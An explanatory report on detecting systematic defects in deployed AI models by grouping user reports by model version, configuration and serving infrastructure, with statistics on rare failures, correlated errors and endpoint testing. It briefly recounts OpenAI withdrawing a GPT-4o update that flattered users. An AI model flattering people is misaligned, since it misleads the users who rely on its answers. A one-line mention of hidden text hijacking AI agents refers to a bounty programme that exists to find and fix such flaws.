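# Finding systematic defects in deployed AI models from user reports grouped by version

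## What user reports can show about a deployed model

Users sometimes report an AI model's failures to its developer or to someone else who collects such reports. Most reports describe a single bad answer, which has two possible explanations. The model may have erred by chance, as all current models sometimes do, or a fault in the model or the machines that run it may be producing the same error for many people. Grouping the reports by model version, settings and place of use is one way to tell which explanation is right. Vaccine and aviation authorities have learned from reports for decades, but the practice is new for AI models.

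Suppose that in late August 2025 a person asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a question in English and gets an English answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. The example comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Nobody can tell from the answer alone what went wrong. It would help a great deal to know whether the same question produces the greeting again, whether other people have seen stray characters and since which day, whether they were all using the same model, and whether people who reach that model through another company's cloud see them too.

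On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to some of its servers, which then occasionally assigned a high probability to words that rarely fit the context. The fault affected requests to the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and requests to Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Customers who used the same models through Amazon or Google were not affected. A table of complaints by date, model and platform would probably have shown which requests were affected and when. Anthropic had no such table, and although it knew that complaints online were rising, it "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". Two other faults were active in the same weeks, with different symptoms and at different rates, so the combined problems looked random.

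### Why one failure settles so little

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, Anthropic keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, but an unlikely token can still come up. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unlucky draw may change the rest of the answer, so the same request can succeed once and fail a minute later even though nobody has changed anything.

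Developers can reduce this randomness with the temperature setting. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, but the same request can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

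The answers varied because of other users' traffic. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with the load. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen. Thinking Machines then rewrote the arithmetic so that the batch size no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. Ordinary services do not usually use arithmetic of this kind.

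Telling a chance error from a defect requires counts across many users, which no single user has. Suppose a model answers a million requests a day, and a stray foreign word appears in one answer in 100,000 normally and in one in 1,000 when the servers are faulty. Ten people see a stray word on a normal day, and 1,000 do on a faulty one. If one in a hundred of them reports it, the developer receives about one report every ten days in the first case and ten reports a day in the second. Each person who sees the word has the same experience in both cases. Trying again hardly helps, because even when the servers are faulty, the chance that ten more attempts reproduce the fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%.

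### The terms

A *systematic defect* is a cause in the weights, settings or serving system that makes a kind of failure more frequent for an identifiable group of requests. The failure may still be rare within that group. For the Thai characters, the group was requests made to three models through Anthropic's own service over a few days.

The *weights* are the trained numbers that make up a model. A *version* (or snapshot) is one fixed set of weights under a dated name, and every copy of a version uses the same numbers. The full name of the model in the Feynman experiment is Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, where 2507 stands for July 2025. A product name such as ChatGPT doesn't identify a single version, because the company may change the version behind it from one week to the next.

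*Configuration* is everything that someone sets other than the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see), the temperature, the tools the model can use, how long it reasons before answering, and the build of the app. Whether an output is a failure can depend on the configuration. For example, a Thai greeting is a fault in a tax assistant but may be right in a language tutor that runs on the same version.

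The *serving system* is the hardware, routing and software that run the model and return its answers. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three manufacturers, and the 25 August fault occurred only on servers with Google's TPU chips. Anthropic attributed all of that summer's problems to its infrastructure, so by its account the weights of Sonnet 4 were the same before, during and after them.

A *report* is a user's account of one or more failures, sent to whoever collects such accounts. Users can send one with the "thumbs down" button in the Claude apps or with the `/bug` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in users, conversations or requests. The number of reports means little without it, because forty reports from 100,000 conversations is a rate of 4 in 10,000, while forty from ten million is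 4 in a million.

A *signal* is a pattern in the reports strong enough to justify an investigation. Ten complaints about Thai characters on one day, after weeks without any, would be a signal but not yet proof of a defect, because a popular post might have prompted ten people to find and report old screenshots.

### Aggregated individual reporting

The general idea has been called aggregated individual reporting since June 2025, when the first version of a position paper on it appeared. The revised version, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), describes a mechanism with three parties: the evaluated system, the affected population and the administrator. Members of the affected population send reports about the system. They can include people who never use it themselves, such as a patient whose doctor does. The administrator collects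 and combines the reports, and may be the developer, a customer or an outside body.

People must then report specific experiences with that system, the administrator must combine the reports over time to describe in detail how the system behaves, and some findings must lead the administrator to act. Dai and colleagues do not count a scheme as aggregated individual reporting if its findings never lead to action.

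In one of their cases, a hospital system buys an AI scribe, software that writes up medical appointments, and invites its clinicians to report the scribe's mistakes, along with the text and their edits. One wrong dose time is a slip, but if many reports concern medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital has found a weakness in the product. It can then tell the company that makes the scribe and warn its staff to check those lines.

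Dai and colleagues let the administrator decide how broadly to define the evaluated system. For finding defects, a whole product is too broad. If half of a product's users are on a faulty version, pooling all users' reports halves the fault's apparent rate. If only one user in fifty is on that version, the fault may be lost among ordinary errors. This is why reports are grouped by version, configuration and place of use.

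Dai and colleagues mainly argue that users find "unknown unknowns", failures that no tester thought to look for. Users bring knowledge of their own work and background, and they use the system for things that nobody planned. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Anthropic's experience in August 2025 supports both points. The company had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations did not capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. This is only one company's experience, and the research on user audits that Dai and colleagues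 cite consists mostly of small case studies, so how much user reports would add to good testing remains an open question.

A developer could also study conversations directly, without user reports. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, groups large numbers of chats by topic. But these chats don't include the user's judgement that something went wrong, and often only the user knows. A report with a transcript also gives engineers a conversation they can examine. To protect privacy, Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, and it gives this as one reason the 2025 faults were hard to reproduce.

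Many complaints go to social media and never reach a collector. That sometimes works, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025, about a week after users began posting examples of its flattery. Dai and colleagues think the case was lucky. The flattery affected nearly everybody, and anyone could produce a funny or alarming screenshot of it. Likes and reposts then served as a rough count of complaints. A failure that affects only a few people and makes a dull post, such as the scribe's errors in dosage times, is unlikely to spread this way.

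Even a careful reading of such posts can't establish a rate. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed the growth almost as it happened, but couldn't have worked out how common such use was without knowing the total amount of use (the exposure).

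Dai and colleagues concede that even when reports are collected deliberately, some people may try to game the system or flood it with complaints, and others will not bother to report or will not know that they can.

### Incident databases and bug bounties

Two older kinds of collection look similar but serve a different purpose. One is the incident database, which gathers events in which AI did harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, keeps one of the largest. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out the events that describe an incident or a hazard. An incident has to involve harm, for example to health, property, human rights or critical infrastructure. A stray Thai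 word in a model's answer would not qualify, and neither would most of what people send through a feedback button. The OECD expects its events to be only a subset of the total, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that numbers each event, likewise describes its contents as "public incidents", meaning events the popular or research press has covered. Its guide for editors defines a report as a piece of evidence about an event. Five articles on one crash therefore count as five reports and one incident, whereas five users with the same failure count as five occurrences for someone looking for a defect.

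The counts in such a database also depend on where its editors look. Atherton (2026), reviewing the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, warns that the editorial process can produce pronounced clusters, and mentions a concentration of reporting from Kosovo in that batch. That concentration is not evidence that AI systems failed more often there. A participant in one of the workshops behind the paper by Rao and colleagues complained more broadly that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". These databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but they cannot supply a report rate for one version of one model, because they don't record how much that version was used and usually miss the many small failures.

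Bug bounties come closer, because a company pays outsiders to report problems they have found in a particular product. But the company judges each submission separately. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It required that attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent work at least 50% of the time. For other flaws that lead directly to harm, it asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These rules make sense for paid reports, since somebody has to check the claim and fix the flaw. But they would exclude reports about the faulty servers in the invented example, where the failure occurred once in 1,000 answers and the user didn't know how to fix it.

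OpenAI's older bounty programme for security flaws excludes safety problems in its models because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directs people who find such problems, or hallucinations, to a separate feedback form. The programme also credits only the first person to report a given vulnerability. In grouped reporting, repeated reports of the same failure are useful because the repetition is evidence that the defect is systematic.

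Two US reporting systems outside AI show the difference between handling reports individually and looking for patterns across them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data. Staff at the vaccine reporting system, by contrast, watch for side effects that appear more often than expected after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered real ones.

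### The order of work

Going from complaints to a decision about a model takes seven steps. The first is to record the version, configuration and place of use when the user sends each report, because a week later the same product name may refer to a different version. Someone then has to sort the free-text reports into kinds of failure by a written rule. They can compare the rate of one kind of failure between versions only after this sorting.

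A difference in rates can have causes other than a defect. A new version may attract different users, or news coverage may make people more likely to complain, so the fourth step is to correct for such bias as far as possible. The fifth is to raise an alarm while reports are still coming in, without raising false alarms too often. An alarm only justifies further investigation. To confirm the defect, engineers rerun the failing requests under chosen versions and settings and count how often they fail.

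The last step is to decide whether to withdraw the version, repair the fault, warn users or do nothing. On 2 September 2025, eight days after the faulty deployment, Anthropic rolled back the change that had produced the Thai characters. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to the checks it runs when deploying new code.

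## What changes when one set of weights serves millions of people

Investigators of car defects also start from users' complaints, but cars differ from one another because a factory builds each one separately and each wears at its own pace. If one driver's brakes fail, the cause may be a badly fitted part, a faulty batch, years of hard driving or the design itself. Investigators have to examine other cars to learn how many share the problem.

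A developer may run thousands of copies of a model version, all with the same weights, which don't change while the copies are in use. A flaw in the weights is therefore in every copy from the day of release, though only some requests trigger it. Once engineers have traced a failure to the weights, they know that every copy has the flaw, but they still have to find out which requests trigger it and how often people make them.

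### A car recall by software version

Vehicle software is a middle case, because different cars can run identical code. In October 2021 Tesla recalled cars that braked for no reason. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the cars came from four model lines and were built between July 2017 and October 2021, but all had firmware release 2021.36.5.2. Tesla used its release records to identify 11,704 cars, and an amended filing in December raised the count to 11,728. Tesla reported that 100% of these cars had the defect.

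The release broke communication between two chips when a car woke from certain low-power modes. The neural networks that process the camera video then ran less consistently, and the car could misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake unnecessarily. Every car on the release had the fault, but it caused this braking only after a particular sequence of events.

Tesla sent out the release late on a Saturday, and complaints began the next morning. Within hours it cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. It switched off automatic braking or restored older software on cars that already had it. Its engineers could reproduce the fault at will by that evening and began sending out a corrected release on Monday morning. All but 17 of the cars had the corrected release by Friday. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

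Grouping these reports by firmware release would have put them all in one row of a table, instead of scattering them across many rows by model line and year of manufacture. Grouping by version also brings together reports of a shared defect in an AI model, but AI models differ from firmware in two ways. A model samples its tokens at random, so engineers may not be able to reproduce a failure at will even when they know its cause. And a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for all users without waiting for them to install an update.

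### Rare failures among a billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). CTV News also reported an OpenAI statement that its models reach more than one billion active users. Both counts are OpenAI's own, but only their rough size matters here.

Suppose a model has 1.2 billion users and one in a million encounters a certain failure each week. That is 1,200 people, and if one in a hundred of them reports it, the company receives 12 reports. If the company had tested the model before release on 10,000 independent cases, each as likely to trigger the failure as one user's week, it would have had about a 1% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, it would have needed about three million cases.

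| Users who meet the failure each week | People affected | Reports, if 1% report it | Chance that 10,000 test cases show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 12 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 120 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 63% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 | 3,600 | 95% |

If all 10,000 cases come out clean, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate 360,000 people a week would meet the failure. This bound comes from the "rule of three". If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

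The calculation overstates the test's chance of finding a failure, because most people make more than one request a week. If each user makes twenty, a failure that affects one user in a million occurs in about one request in 20 million, and a test of 10,000 single requests has a 0.05% chance of showing it. But testers who already suspect a failure can find it far sooner by writing all their cases about it.

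Twelve reports are also easy to miss. If one user in a hundred meets a failure of any kind each week, and one in a hundred of those users reports it, 120,000 reports arrive and only one in 10,000 of them is about this failure. The 1.2 billion users are also split across versions, and a version that serves a tenth of them would produce about one report of this failure a week.

### How much evidence many reports contain

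Because every copy has the same weights, people who make similar requests tend to meet the same failure. Their reports are correlated, and correlated observations contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If *n* observations are equally variable and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is as uncertain as the average of

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations. With *ρ* = 0 this is simply *n*, and with *ρ* = 1 it is one, however many observations there are. For anything in between, *n*ₑ can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

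*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured *ρ* for copies of four small open models that answered two-option questions about common misconceptions. Errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated market, forty copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.5. Raising the temperature helped a little. For one of the models, an increase from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. Questions that people often get wrong may inflate these figures, and larger models may behave differently.

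The strength of a cluster of reports as evidence depends on the question. If forty students are assigned the same physics exercise and all report the same wrong answer from the model, there is little doubt that this version gets the exercise wrong. But the reports all concern one exercise, so they add little more than a single report would to the evidence that this version is worse at physics than the previous one.

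*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows how this mistake can produce a false finding. In one sample, ten AI judges, made from five open models with two kinds of prompt each, chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, giving 1,000 votes. A test that treated the votes as independent found a significant preference (*z* = 2.03, where 1.96 is the usual threshold), but a test that counted each pair once did not (*z* = 1.52). The two tests disagreed in this way in 28% of samples for one category of question, but in at most 2% for two others. Analysts of user reports can guard against the same mistake by counting distinct requests as well as reports.

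The opposite mistake is to treat one fault as several. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined faulty programs written by language models and found that many programs that failed on different inputs had the same underlying fault. The faults were also concentrated in particular models. Of 254 programs that ran too slowly because of one such fault, 209 came from four models. Users reporting such failures would describe different symptoms, and the common cause might become clear only when someone grouped the reports by model.

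When each version serves millions of people, almost any difference between two versions becomes statistically significant. Suppose two versions each handle 100 million conversations, and users press "thumbs down" in 1.00% of them with the old version and 1.01% with the new one. If the conversations are independent, the difference is about seven times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. But the difference is only one extra "thumbs down" per 10,000 conversations, which may not be worth investigating. With 10,000 conversations per version, the same difference would be less than a tenth of its standard error.

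A small difference in the overall complaint rate can still matter if it is concentrated in one group. Suppose the overall rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, and all the extra complaints come from a language that accounts for one conversation in 1,000. The complaint rate in that language has then risen from 1% to 11%. An analyst therefore needs to know how large a difference is and which group it comes from, which a significance test doesn't show.

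### Changing every copy at once

When a developer moves all its users to a new version on the same day, no comparison group remains. An analyst can compare the weeks before and after, but the start of the school term or a newspaper story about the release may also have changed the complaints. Tesla had sent its faulty release only to drivers in a limited test programme, so the rest of its fleet was still running other software. Developers can keep a similar comparison group by releasing a new model version in stages.

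Earlier test results are a poor substitute for a comparison group. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply rules that contain chains of exceptions, such as the terms of an insurance policy. Several of its results did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompts and test software, although nobody had announced a new version. On one later set of twenty cases, three models each failed only one or two, so chance may explain some of the change. But someone who sees a model fail today and looks up its score from last month may be comparing two different systems.

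A repair also reaches everybody at once, which is mostly an advantage. If a flaw affects 1,200 people a week, one change to the weights can end it for all of them on the same day. But the repair also exposes all 1.2 billion users to any new flaw it introduces. If that flaw affects one user in 100,000 each week, 12,000 people a week will run into it, and a test of 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of catching it beforehand. Repairs don't reach everybody when anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't change the copies people already have.

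### Same weights, different systems

Users of the same version can have different experiences, because the configuration and the serving system also affect the answers, and both can differ from one user to the next. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) traced user-reported failures in three families of open models to their causes. Most came from the environment and infrastructure or from the user's own configuration (74% for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 58% for DeepSeek). People who run open models have to install and configure them, so these shares are probably too high for a hosted chatbot. Still, the three families had much the same symptoms, mainly crashes and incorrect functioning, so similar complaints from many users of one model are only weak evidence of a defect in its weights.

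### When many decisions rest on the same model

Many companies build products on the same few models, so one flaw can affect the same person at a bank, a clinic and an employer, and any reports she makes go to three different organisations. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar systems *algorithmic monoculture*, and they have tried to measure how far it leads to repeated failures for the same people.

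In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For two systems that each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 1%, so if both fail the same 5% of people, the ratio is 5. The researchers trained sets of models on census and credit data, giving the models in each set either the same records or separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but hardly changed average error rates, so testing one model at a time would not have revealed the difference.

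Results for products built on one pretrained model were mixed. The text experiments adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks. Shared failures were most pronounced when the original weights stayed fixed, and changing only 0.08% of the weights reduced these failures about as much as changing all the weights. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared base. Knowing that two products share a base model is therefore not enough to tell whether they will fail the same people.

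*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in commercial systems, comparing three services per task on eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. All three failed on 12.9%, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent. Later improvements did little for cases that all three services got wrong. Such cases made up 27% of the errors a service could have fixed when it improved, but on average only 10% of those it did fix.

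Large language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against one third for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after controlling for the company that made them.

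In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, even after allowing for how tempting each wrong option was, which they estimated from other models' answers. The excess agreement was about half as large among the pairs whose writing patterns differed most, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten the two models' texts together. Hossain and colleagues instead allowed for how difficult each item was for weaker models, and this hardly changed the correlation between the errors of the six leading models they tested on 400 pairs. Their strongest judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91–93% of these pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes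 the three worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits what a second model can contribute to an investigation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If someone reports a wrong legal answer and another company's model gives the same answer, that is weak evidence that the user was mistaken. Moving users to the second model won't help them if it shares the flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasts, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes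 in training.

Relying on the same system can do harm even when it is the most accurate one available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model in which two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm and it makes a mistake, the firm that hires second has to use the same mistaken ranking instead of a fresh one. For any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by using, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if both made their own rankings. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often or how large the loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in another model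 of a hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question another common complaint, that a single algorithm shuts more people out. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This is a good reply about jobs, but it does not apply to wrong answers. Correct answers are not in limited supply, so when ten services give someone the same bad advice, nobody else gets better advice as a result.

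Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in monoculture. When one algorithm makes every decision, investigators can trace a bad outcome directly to it and may find it easier to detect and remove the cause. With many algorithms, the outcome depends on how they interact. For AI models, investigators have this advantage only if they know which version produced each reported answer.

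## Recording the version and configuration behind each report

A user can describe what went wrong but usually can't tell which version or settings produced the answer. Only the company that runs the model has that information, and it can be hard to recover later. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable loan. The bank's risk team receives the complaint months afterwards and needs to know which version was live at the time, which prompt templates and sampling settings it used, and which customers had the feature switched on. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many companies these details are scattered across training records, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

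A collector can avoid this search by saving the details as soon as a report arrives. The table shows an invented record for an AI scribe that wrote down the wrong time for a dose.

| Field | Who knows it | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | User | The note gives the second dose at noon | Identifies the kind of failure |
| What the user expected | User | An evening dose, as dictated | Shows why the user thinks it is a failure |
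| Severity | User | A nurse caught it before anyone acted | Helps decide what to investigate first |
| Purpose | User | Writing up a clinic visit | Shows who else might meet the failure |
| Version | Provider | Weights dated 2026-08-14 | Separates old weights from new |
| System prompt version | Provider | Prompt 41 | Finds faults in the standing instructions |
| Reasoning effort | Provider | Low | Finds failures that occur when the model reasons only briefly |
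| Client build | Provider | Tablet app 5.2.1 | Finds faults in the app |
| Tools | Provider | Medicine lookup on | Finds faults in what the tools return |
| Feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) | Provider | Short summaries on | Finds faults in features still on trial |
| Route | Provider | Through a cloud reseller | Separates direct from resold access |
| Cluster (group of servers) | Provider | Cluster 7 | Finds badly configured servers |
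| Hardware | Provider | Chip type B | Finds faults that occur on one kind of chip |
| Region | Provider | Ireland | Finds faults in a local deployment |
| Time | Provider | 3 September, 14:20 | Links the failure to recent changes |

Two companies may share the provider's part. The company that makes the scribe knows its own system prompt, app and feature flags, while the model's developer knows the version and the hardware. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies in such a chain use shared identifiers so they can link their records later. The provider should also log these fields for requests that nobody reports, so analysts know each group's exposure.

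### Why users should not fill in the technical fields

Users who have to name a version will often guess, and wrong guesses can make a version look defective when it isn't. Suppose a new version handles 10,000 out of a million conversations, and users report one conversation in 1,000 on either version. The old version gets 990 reports and the new one gets 10. If 5% of the people reporting the old version name the new one, perhaps because they have just read about its launch, about 50 reports are wrongly counted against the new version. It then appears to have 60 reports from 10,000 conversations, six times its true rate.

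In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers said they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the location. But most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text. Security researchers, who send in many such reports, warned that too many required fields would mean fewer reports.

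A request identifier solves both problems. When the server receives a message, it creates a random code as the identifier, logs it with the version, settings, cluster and time, and sends it to the app with the answer. If the user presses the report button, the app sends the code with the user's comments, and the collector's software finds the matching log entry and copies the technical fields into the record. OpenAI, for example, can link feedback on its programming tool Codex to the hardware that served the user. The software should copy the fields immediately, because companies often delete logs after a few weeks.

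Longpre and colleagues designed their own form, also called FLARE-AI, which draws on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and covers the user's part of the table in more detail. For instance, it has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, because flattery may look minor in one conversation but serious across millions. It also has fields for who could exploit the flaw and whether the reporter plans to publish it.

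The form covers the provider's part in less detail. It has fields for the system and its version, but the paper lists none for reasoning effort, feature flags or hardware. That is reasonable for a public form about any company's model, since the reporter can't see these details. The developer can look them up if the reporter includes the optional session identifier. Early testers asked for an "unknown" option, because without one people had to pick a model even when they weren't sure.

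The version field in the paper's own example contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name OpenAI used for several dated versions in turn, so it doesn't identify the exact version. The example also rates the flaw as "uncommon", which a single reporter can rarely know. A provider that adds a report button to its own product can fill in the version automatically and estimate how common a failure is by counting reports.

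### When the label is wrong

A product name can refer to different versions over time, and even a model's full name isn't always reliable. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected a change in the answers from outside, and the company's public changelog confirmed it. Anyone who sorted reports by the requested name would have blamed the old model for the new one's mistakes. The log should therefore contain both the model name the user's software requested and the version that answered.

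Some products also choose a model for each message, sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger one. If only the small model has a defect, counting reports by product name combines both models' reports and hides the defect. Counting by model name can also hide a defect when only some of the model's servers are faulty. Chauvin and colleagues note that Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at their peak, so most requests with that label were unaffected even then.

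One conversation can involve several versions if the product switches between models, the user returns after an update, or a programming session lasting days continues through a release. Suppose the old version misreads a date in its third answer, and the new version, which has the whole conversation as input, repeats the date in the twelfth. If the user reports the twelfth answer and the record contains only that answer's version, the error will be attributed to the new version. To prevent this, the provider can keep a request identifier for every answer and let the user mark the first wrong one. If the user doesn't know which it was, analysts can put the report in a separate group for mixed conversations. An app that has been open for days may also be an old build sending requests to new weights.

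Resellers can also change a model's configuration. Companies usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, and many firms offer APIs for models they did not make. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 36 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers one model) for two open models. Ten of them used heavily compressed weights, added a system prompt or ignored the user's temperature setting. Providers don't necessarily intend to deceive users with such changes, and even the developer of one of the models applied a penalty against repetition at its own endpoint.

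In other cases, it is unclear which model the user was using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One service sold access to models labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but their answers to sets of mathematics and science questions differed statistically from those of the official models. If a user of that service reports a failure to OpenAI, the report may be about a model that OpenAI doesn't run.

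### Testing a model from outside

Unlike a provider, an outside collector can't check the provider's logs. Dai and colleagues point out that the collector has almost no information beyond what people put in their reports, while the developer knows when it released each update. But an outsider can test whether an endpoint serves the expected model by comparing many of its answers with those of a reference copy.

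Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a method for doing this, which still serves as a baseline for newer ones. In outline:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect ten continuations of each prompt. Collect ten more from the endpoint, with the same temperature and length limit.
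3. Compare the texts for each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character. Average this similarity for pairs from the reference, pairs from the endpoint and mixed pairs.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets as *D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(reference, endpoint), where *S* is the average similarity.
5. Shuffle the texts for each prompt between the two sets at random, recalculate *D*, and repeat this about 1,000 times. If the real *D* is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

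If the endpoint serves the same model, mixed pairs should be about as similar as the others. If the average similarity is 0.6 for every kind of pair, *D* is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the average rises to 0.7 for endpoint pairs and falls to 0.5 for mixed pairs, *D* is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.3.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that ten continuations per prompt gave the test a median power (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a difference doesn't show that the provider swapped the model, since the samples suggested that this endpoint just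 gave less varied answers. It also doesn't show that the answers are worse, because distance was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming tasks.

Later researchers have worried more about providers who cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider could recognise test questions and use the right model only for those, or mix in a cheaper model's answers at random. It found that text-only tests resist some of these tricks but not others, and that tests using the model's token probabilities give stronger guarantees where a provider reveals them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and takes only one answer to each from the endpoint. The auditor ranks that answer among many generated by a local model, and if the two models are the same, every rank is equally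 likely.

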